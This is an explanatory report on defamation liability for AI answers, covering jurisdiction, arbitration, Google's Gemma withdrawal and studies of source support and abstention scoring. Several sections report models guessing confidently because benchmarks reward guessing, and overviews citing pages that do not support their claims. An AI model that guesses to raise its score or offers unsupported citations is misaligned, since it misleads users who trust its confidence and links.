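An audit could show whether refusals differ by country. Researchers would ask one model the same questions about the same people, in one language and at the same time, from several countries. They would have to repeat each question many times, because answers vary even when the conditions are the same. They would also have to ask about people from each country, since a developer might base its rules on where the subject lives instead of where the user is. None of the published accounts of the blocked names includes such a comparison.

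There is therefore fairly good evidence that OpenAI did not limit its name blocks to countries with strict laws, but it comes from a handful of names and mostly American testers. We can also infer little from it about broader refusals. Refusing every question about criminal records would make a system much less useful than blocking Hood's name would, so a developer would have more reason to limit that refusal to countries where the answers could lead to expensive legal claims.

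### The withdrawal of Gemma

Google's Gemma is an open model that developers can download and run themselves. Google also offered it through AI Studio, a website for developers. At a Senate hearing in 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn questioned a Google representative about Gemma inventing news articles that linked her and Robby Starbuck to false child abuse allegations. She then found that Gemma also produced links to fake articles when asked about accusations against her, according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025).

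Blackburn published a letter to Google's chief executive on Friday, October 31. Hours later Google announced that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio (Whitwam, 2025, *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator’s complaint*). Google was vague about the reason, but the timing makes the letter a likely cause. Google said it had not meant consumers to use Gemma for factual questions. Developers could still use it through an API (Android Authority, 2025, *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet*). Three weeks later Blackburn sent a second letter complaining that Google had not responded meaningfully.

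As a US senator, Blackburn would have to prove actual malice to win a defamation suit, so Google's expected liability to her was low. Google still withdrew Gemma from the service within hours, while Wolf River Electric, which faces a much easier legal standard, ended up in court. Blackburn's political influence explains this difference better than the strictness of the law does. The withdrawal did not make Gemma more accurate for the developers who continued to use it.

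### Italy and the late European launches

Developers sometimes treat countries differently. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT there, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Visitors from Italian internet addresses saw a message that OpenAI had disabled the service "at the request of the Italian Garante" (quoted in ISACA's *AI Systems Training Pause Sought*).

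The Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023) lists the conditions OpenAI had to meet by April 30 to have the order lifted. They concerned transparency, the legal basis for using personal data, and the rights of users and non-users, including the right to have inaccurate data corrected. False output was therefore part of the dispute, though not under defamation law. OpenAI restored access in late April.

Blocking Italian users was also an odd way to protect Italians from false answers, because a user in France could still ask ChatGPT about someone in Rome and receive an invented accusation. Defamation raises the same problem, since the reader and the victim may live in different countries. A regional block therefore prevents only some of the harm to local people but denies local users the whole service.

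Several AI products have reached the EU late, usually with a stated reason. Google opened its chatbot Bard to American and British users in March 2023 but did not launch it in the EU until July, after Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked for more information about privacy. In June 2024 Meta postponed its AI assistant in Europe because the same regulator had asked it to delay training on public posts. Apple withheld Apple Intelligence features from the EU that month and blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law that requires large platforms to work with rivals' products.

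None of these explanations mentions defamation. Companies may prefer to blame rules they are lobbying against, as Apple was. The order of the launches is better evidence because it does not depend on what anyone said. Google launched AI Overviews in the UK in August 2024 and in Australia that October, but not in Germany or Ireland until March 2025. If strict defamation law had been the main obstacle, the UK and Australian launches should have been delayed too, since claimants there do not have to prove fault. Language cannot explain the difference either, because Ireland is mostly English-speaking.

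The pattern fits EU-wide rules much better, such as privacy and competition law, and perhaps copyright, because press publishers in the EU have special rights over online use of their articles. It is hard to separate copyright from the other reasons without a clear statement from Google.

### Where a claimant can sue

A developer gains little by keeping its headquarters or servers in a lenient country if victims can sue it at home. In *Dow Jones v. Gutnick* (2002), Australia's High Court let a Melbourne businessman sue in Victoria over an article on an American publisher's servers in New Jersey. The judges reasoned that publication happens where people read the words. A chatbot's answer to a user in Melbourne would likewise count as published there.

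EU rules depend partly on where the defendant is based. Claimants can always sue a company in the member state where it has its seat. In *eDate Advertising* (2011), the Court of Justice held that victims of an online publication can also claim for all their damage where their interests are centered, usually where they live. They can sue in other member states where people could read the statement, but only for the damage done there. The Court added in *Bolagsupplysningen* (2017) that they cannot use those other courts to have the statement removed or corrected. An Austrian who wanted Google to delete an accusation could therefore sue in Austria or Ireland, but could not choose whichever EU court was most favorable.

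If the defendant is outside the EU, each member state mostly applies its own rules on jurisdiction, as the Hamburg court did when it accepted the case against xAI.

Corporate location matters more to data protection regulators. In November 2024, OpenAI's *Privacy Policy* (2024) listed its Irish subsidiary as the controller for users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, and a San Francisco company as the controller for users in the UK. The Irish presence moved supervision of OpenAI to Dublin and later led a Rome court to annul the Italian fine. This is the closest thing on record to regulatory arbitrage through corporate structure. But many American technology companies have Irish subsidiaries, for tax and other reasons, and nothing shows that OpenAI chose Ireland to get a softer regulator.

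Section 9 of the Defamation Act 2013 helps foreign developers by barring English courts from hearing a claim against a defendant based outside the UK unless England and Wales is "clearly the most appropriate place" to sue, of all the places where the statement was published. Parliament wanted to discourage foreigners from suing in London over cases with little connection to England. In *Wright v. Ver* (2020), the Court of Appeal applied the rule against Craig Wright, who lived in England and had sued a bitcoin investor based abroad for calling him a fraud. The statements had many more readers in the US, and Wright had an international reputation.

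An English accountant with English clients should have little trouble with section 9. Someone known in several countries would need to show where people had read the false answers, and usually only the developer has those records. A developer could exploit this by providing its British service from San Francisco, but that would not block an ordinary local claim like the accountant's.

Claimants choose courts as well, and Starbuck's choice of Delaware probably helped his claim survive Google's motion to dismiss.

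Some court orders also reach beyond the country that issues them. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook Ireland* (2019), a case about insults to an Austrian politician, the Court of Justice held that EU law does not stop national courts from ordering a host to remove a post worldwide. The Munich judges likewise refused to limit their order against Google to Germany. Such an order weakens the case for regional blocks, because a developer that must suppress an accusation in many countries has little reason to leave it available in the others.

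### Enforcement in the United States

A foreign court can order an American developer to pay, but the claimant cannot collect the money in California unless an American court agrees to enforce the order. In 2017, Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order that Google remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide. Google then persuaded a federal judge in California to block the order's enforcement in the US under Section 230.

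Congress went further on defamation with the *Securing the Protection of our Enduring and Established Constitutional Heritage Act* (2010), known as the SPEECH Act, which stops federal and state courts from enforcing foreign libel judgments that do not meet American standards. It targeted libel tourism, which the Congressional Research Service's *The SPEECH Act* defines as suing abroad to benefit from laws that favor claimants.

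Suppose the accountant won damages in England and all the developer's money was in California. English law presumes falsity and requires no fault, so it gives speech less protection than the First Amendment does. She would therefore have to prove that a California court applying American law would have found the developer liable too. In practice she would have to argue much of her case again, this time with evidence of falsity and at least negligence.

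She would also have to show that the English court's jurisdiction met American standards of due process. Davis Wright Tremaine's *US Congress Passes Historic Libel Tourism Bill* (2010) explains that foreign courts had taken cases against American writers because a few people had downloaded their work, while American courts want evidence that a website targeted the place where the case is brought. A developer that sells subscriptions in England and provides answers to English users seems to target England more clearly than a local American newspaper with a website does.

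Finally, if the developer provides an interactive computer service, the accountant would have to prove that her judgment was consistent with Section 230. Without an appeals court ruling on invented accusations, she might have to pay for the test case herself. If she lost on any of these grounds, she would normally have to pay the developer's legal fees.

The developer would not lose these protections by defending itself in England. If it were an American company, it could also act first by asking a federal court to declare the judgment unenforceable, though it would then bear the burden of proof.

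The Act applies only to foreign defamation judgments, but it defines defamation broadly, including similar claims that speech is false or has caused emotional distress. Its definition of a foreign court also includes administrative bodies. A developer might argue that these definitions cover a GDPR order over a false answer. That argument is probably wrong, because a duty to keep accurate data differs from a claim about reputation, but the Act's wording gives it some support.

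The Act does not protect assets outside the United States. Google and OpenAI have subsidiaries and many customers in Europe, so a claimant with an EU judgment against the right corporate entity may never need an American court. The Act mainly benefits developers with no money or staff abroad, which can offer a chatbot worldwide and treat most foreign libel judgments as hard to collect. This creates an opportunity for arbitrage, but growing companies lose it when they open offices and sell services in other countries.

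### Arbitration in Battle v. Microsoft

A developer can also use its contracts to keep a claim out of court. Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator in Maryland, complained that Microsoft's search engine, Bing, confused him with a convicted terrorist with a similar name. A short summary in the search results implied that he had been sentenced for seditious conspiracy, according to The Daily Record's *Courts test new frontier of defamation law as AI enters the mix*. He sued over Bing and the chatbot Copilot in July 2023, without a lawyer.

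In *Battle v. Microsoft Corporation* (2024), Judge Lydia Kay Griggsby of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland sent the dispute to arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides instead of a judge or jury. Battle had opened a Microsoft account in December 2003 and accepted later versions of the company's terms. The arbitration clause covered any dispute about Microsoft's services, including Bing and Copilot, and defined "dispute" to be "as broad as it can be". Griggsby paused the lawsuit without considering whether Microsoft had defamed Battle.

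Griggsby's reasoning is open to question. She found that Battle's claims arose from his own use of Bing and Copilot. But an accusation harms someone's reputation when other people read it, and Battle would have suffered the same harm if he had never opened an account. He did not make that argument effectively, and Griggsby noted that he had not substantively answered Microsoft's points. A claimant with a lawyer might get a different result.

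Battle also objected that Microsoft had introduced new terms after he sued. He had clicked to accept an update in October 2023, three months into the case, but the 2022 version already contained materially the same clause. Other claimants could be bound in a similar way, because people often discover a false answer by using the product themselves and may have to accept its terms to do so. Someone who has never accepted them can still go to court.

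Arbitration could also weaken the remedy. Microsoft's terms let an arbitrator order relief for the individual claimant but not relief that would affect other people. Microsoft could argue that this rules out the order Battle most needs, one changing what Bing shows everyone else about him. An arbitrator's decision also sets no precedent for other victims.

The clause applies only to US residents and US-based businesses, so it removes claims from US courts, where defamation law is the most lenient of the four regimes. A company trying to escape strict defamation law would want the clause most in England and Australia. General efforts to avoid American juries and class actions, along with the limits European consumer law places on such clauses, better explain why Microsoft's contract differs by country.

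Battle is solid evidence that terms of service can change where a victim must bring a claim, though it is a single ruling against a man without a lawyer. The evidence that defamation law affects where developers choose to operate is much weaker. No developer appears to have said publicly that it left a country or withheld a product for that reason. Companies might not disclose such a motive, but the early British and Australian launches suggest that it has not been a strong one.

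## Whether liability makes answers more accurate

Defamation law seems to have had little effect on where developers offer their products. It could still affect their accuracy, by giving developers a reason to build systems that base answers on sources or decline questions when unsure. Several 2026 studies measured how well AI systems do these things, though none set out to test the law's effect.

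### How grounding works

A fully grounded system retrieves documents relevant to the question, writes an answer from them, checks each claim against the documents, and corrects or withholds any claim that fails. The first two steps are called retrieval-augmented generation. Google's AI Overviews work roughly this way, using a version of its Gemini model alongside its search rankings, as Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery explain in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026). Google has said that for this reason the overviews "generally don't hallucinate" the way other language models might.

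To test that statement, Xu and colleagues built the kind of checker a developer could run before showing an answer. A language model split each overview into single claims and replaced pronouns with names so that each claim made sense by itself. The model then compared each claim with the text of the cited pages and recorded whether the pages supported it, contradicted it, conflicted with one another or did not mention it.

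In the accountant's case, such a checker would approve the accusation if it compared only surnames. If it also compared first names, towns and dates, it should find that the pages describe someone else, and the developer could then remove the claim or show only the links.

Errors can enter at every step. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), republished from the New York Times, reports that an AI Overview said Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, when it opened in 1986. Of the three linked pages, one gave no opening date, another was inexact, and the third, from Wikipedia, gave both years. The article also reports that Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a made-up ranking of technology journalists who compete at eating hot dogs. A day later, Google listed him first and cited a championship he had invented. The answer would have passed a source check,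 because Germain's page supported it.

The system can also misread a good source. One overview linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame's website, which lists the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, and said there was no record of his induction. Checking the answer against the source should catch this kind of error.

Automated checkers make mistakes too. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) used one called HallOumi on overviews about health. In a sample of 100 statements, people judged 67 to be supported by their sources, but HallOumi rejected 16 of those. A developer that withheld everything HallOumi rejected would have lost almost a quarter of the statements people judged to be supported.

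### Accuracy and source support in 2026

At the request of The New York Times, the AI startup Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews on 4,326 factual questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark that OpenAI created. The overviews were correct 85 percent of the time in October 2025 and 91 percent in February 2026, after Google upgraded them from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3.

Source support was much worse. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports that only 39 percent of the 1,609 overviews Oumi could check in full gave the right answer and had support for every claim. On the 158 questions where Oumi could compare the two Gemini versions, correct answers rose from 89 to 94 percent, but answers that were correct and fully supported fell from 52 to 38 percent. This small sample suggests that the overviews became more accurate but harder to verify.

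Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble what people search for. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on a corrected version, which Google prefers, are within about three percentage points of their SimpleQA scores. This answers the objection about errors but not the one about what people search for.

Xu and colleagues avoided the second problem by using 55,393 trending searches from March and April 2026. They extracted 98,020 claims from the resulting overviews and found that 11 percent lacked proper support. The cited pages did not mention 7 percent of all claims, contradicted 2.7 percent and disagreed with one another about 1.4 percent. The accusations against the Munich publishers would fall within the 7 percent, because they appeared on none of the linked pages. The true share of unsupported claims may be lower than 11 percent, because the researchers could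 not read social media pages. If those pages supported every claim they might have, about 5 percent of all claims would remain unsupported.

Agnoli and colleagues got much less encouraging results for health when they tested 3,611 questions in September 2026. They estimated that sources supported 57 percent of the cited statements, with an uncertainty range of 45 to 69 percent. A fifth of all statements were factual claims with no citation. Xu and colleagues had found support for 95 percent of health claims, but they examined only 74 health overviews and used simpler questions and a different checker. The support rate evidently depends a good deal on what researchers ask and how they check.

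Agnoli and colleagues also graded the overviews against criteria written by physicians, and found that better-supported overviews were no more accurate. Overviews without any citations scored about as well as the others. This may be because Gemini answers from what it learned in training and finds pages to cite afterwards. If so, citations do little to prevent errors.

This result may not apply to false accusations. A model's training data contains a lot about common illnesses, so the model can often answer questions about them correctly without a source. The data probably contains almost nothing about the accountant, so checking answers about someone like her against the linked pages should prevent more errors.

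None of these studies counted false accusations separately. Both academic teams also ran their searches with American settings, so their results cannot show whether Google's answers are more accurate in countries with stricter laws.

### When a system should decline to answer

If a system finds no good source, it has to guess or decline to answer. A test can create the same trade-off as expected liability. Suppose the test gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and a penalty of *k* points for a wrong answer. If a system has probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) points on average, so it should answer only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). That threshold is 50 percent if *k* = 1 and 90 percent if *k* = 9. At 80 percent confidence, answering earns an average of 0.6 points if *k* = 1 but loses an average of 1 point if *k* = 9.

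Most tests set *k* at zero, so they reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They add that giving a model a search engine does not solve the problem, because the tests still reward guessing whenever the search fails.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that adding a few special tests for hallucination is unlikely to solve the problem while the main tests still reward guessing. It proposes adding a penalty for wrong answers to the main tests and stating the required confidence in the instructions. Some school exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties.

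Fortune (2025) reported in March that eight AI search tools had given wrong answers to more than 60 percent of questions about the origin of news excerpts, and that they were generally bad at declining to answer. Later that year, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one (*k* = 1) and gives zero points for declining. An overall score of zero means that a model gave as many wrong answers as right ones. At first only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

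By late 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 54, even though the testing company had removed questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* also reports a "hallucination rate", the proportion of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. The rate was 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly but scored 46 because it also made more mistakes.

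The published scores are enough to estimate how many answers were right and wrong, and therefore what the same answers would score under other penalties.

| Model | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong, per 100 questions | Score if *k* = 0 | Score if *k* = 1 | Score if *k* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 4.6 | 59 | 54 | 18 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 68 | 46 | −130 |

Fable is the better model if wrong answers carry no penalty, but much worse if the penalty is high. Anthropic could presumably train it to decline more often if customers or courts punished errors more heavily. So far, the company's recent models have declined less often. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 answered more often when unsure than Opus 4.8 had, which raised its hallucination rate by 14 percentage points to 50 percent. Fable 5.1 also guessed more than Fable 5, and its extra right and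 wrong answers cancelled out in its score, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). With a penalty above 1 for each wrong answer, the extra guessing would have lowered the score.

### Liability as the penalty

Kalai and colleagues write that the ideal penalty for an error might reflect its likely harm, but they consider this impractical for a test because the harm depends on the question and the user. Courts make that kind of assessment when they award damages. The prospect of high damages would give a developer reason to require a model to be more confident before it answers questions about someone's criminal record than questions about a museum's opening date.

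In practice, liability is a very rough penalty, because a false answer costs the developer money only if someone discovers it and brings a claim. Suppose a correct answer earns one cent and a successful claim costs $10,000. Then *k* is 1 if one false answer in a million leads to such a claim, and 10 if one in 100,000 does, which raises the required confidence from 50 to 91 percent. No developer can estimate such small probabilities well.

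Nor does the penalty depend only on accuracy, since warnings can lower it and complaints can raise it while the answer stays the same.

Even a well-chosen penalty would not help much if the system's confidence did not match its accuracy. A model that is right 60 percent of the time when it reports 95 percent confidence would keep giving answers that its developer should want it to withhold. Kalai and colleagues suggest checking for this by giving a model different confidence thresholds and comparing its error rates. A developer could run the same check on questions about people before deciding which of those questions its system should answer.

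### Whether a ruling has changed any answers

The only published check of a chatbot after a ruling appears to be a brief one by the German news site heise online. Its article *LG Hamburg* reports that a journalist asked Grok, after the Hamburg order against xAI, whether taxes funded Campact. Grok correctly answered that they did not. When asked about the order, it confirmed that a court had issued one and said that it adjusts its responses to comply with the law.

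This is weak evidence that the order improved Grok. The journalist reported one question and no earlier answer to it for comparison. Grok might have answered correctly before the order, or found the right answer in news coverage of the case. Grok's statement about adjusting its responses proves as little as the AI's supposed confession of bias in Starbuck's case.

There is better evidence that complaints can change what a system writes about one person or business. The changes made after Brian Hood and the Munich publishers complained dealt with the specific errors they had raised, so the complaints are a plausible cause. But correcting one accusation does not make a system more accurate about anyone else, and Keene's allegations suggest it may not even protect the same person for long.

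No study appears to have tested whether a ruling improved a whole system, which would require asking the system about people who had never complained. Researchers could choose people who share a name with a convicted criminal and ask about them before and after the ruling, both in Germany and in a country without a similar decision. They would also have to count the questions the system declined, since it could reduce its errors by answering fewer questions.

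### Proposals for a general duty of truthfulness

Some researchers want the law to cover false answers that defame nobody. *Truthful AI* (Owain Evans and colleagues, 2021) proposes that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognized this. The standard does not require proof that a machine intended to deceive. New institutions would test systems before release and examine their statements afterwards, and the standard could become stricter as the technology improved.

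In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell use the term "careless speech" for plausible, confident answers that contain inaccuracies, misleading references or biased information. They argue that such answers can gradually damage science, education and public knowledge even if no single error does much harm. They find only limited duties of truth in EU law, mostly for particular sectors, and propose a broader one for companies that provide language models. They draw partly on the German ruling about Google's search suggestions.

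A duty of this kind would cover the wrong date for the Marley museum, an error that gives nobody a reason to sue. It could also address a system's overall error rate, which individual claims rarely do.

In the United States, a general ban on false AI answers would face a serious free speech objection if courts treat those answers as speech. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and most justices rejected the idea that speech loses protection merely because it is false. A rule limited to what companies promise customers about accuracy would be easier to defend.

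A strict duty could also deprive users of many correct answers. Suppose a system is 80 percent confident in each of 100 answers, and 80 of them are correct. A rule requiring 90 percent confidence would block all 100, removing 20 errors and 80 correct answers. That might be worthwhile for questions about criminal records but not for suggestions about where to look for a lost document. Labelling answers as uncertain, instead of withholding them, could sometimes let users benefit from the correct ones, provided they notice the label.

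The hardest problem is deciding who judges what is true. Evans and colleagues warn that political interests could capture the institutions that judge AI statements and use them for censorship or propaganda. Wachter and colleagues favor open, democratic processes for aligning models with the truth, but a majority can be wrong about a scientific or historical question. Even simple facts cause disputes. For example, Google objected to some of the SimpleQA answers, and Wikipedia's page on the museum gives two dates.

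A narrower duty would require a company to check that its citations support what its system writes. A court could decide whether a linked page mentions the Munich publishers without deciding whether they are honest. Such a check would have caught the accusation against them, and it would make answers easier for readers to verify. It would not stop a system from repeating a source's false claims, and the health study suggests that better support may not make answers on well-covered subjects more accurate.

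### Customer demand

Competition for customers explains the recent gains in accuracy better than liability does. Google's overviews improved on SimpleQA between October 2025 and February 2026, which was before the Munich ruling and coincided with a new model. The gains on AA-Omniscience also cover subjects such as software engineering, where a wrong answer is unlikely to defame anyone. Businesses can compare AI models' scores before buying.

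Google also seems cautious about some subjects for reasons other than liability. Xu and colleagues found overviews on 7.5 percent of political searches, compared with 13.7 percent of all searches. They collected the results in the US, where politicians suing for defamation have to prove actual malice. Concern about its reputation or politicians' reactions is therefore a more likely explanation than liability for Google's restraint, as it was when Google withdrew Gemma.

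But customers do not always reward truthfulness. A business that mainly wants more correct answers may prefer a model that guesses, as Fable 5.1 does, especially if its staff can catch the mistakes. Ordinary users are less able to catch them. Google's search features gave correct and incorrect answers with similar confidence, according to a Common Sense report covered in Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026). Parents and schools could not switch the features off.

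Demand may be particularly weak for answers that are properly grounded in their sources. Agnoli and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people trust AI answers more when the answers include citations, but rarely check an AI overview against its sources. A developer can therefore win trust by adding links, whether or not the linked pages support the answer.
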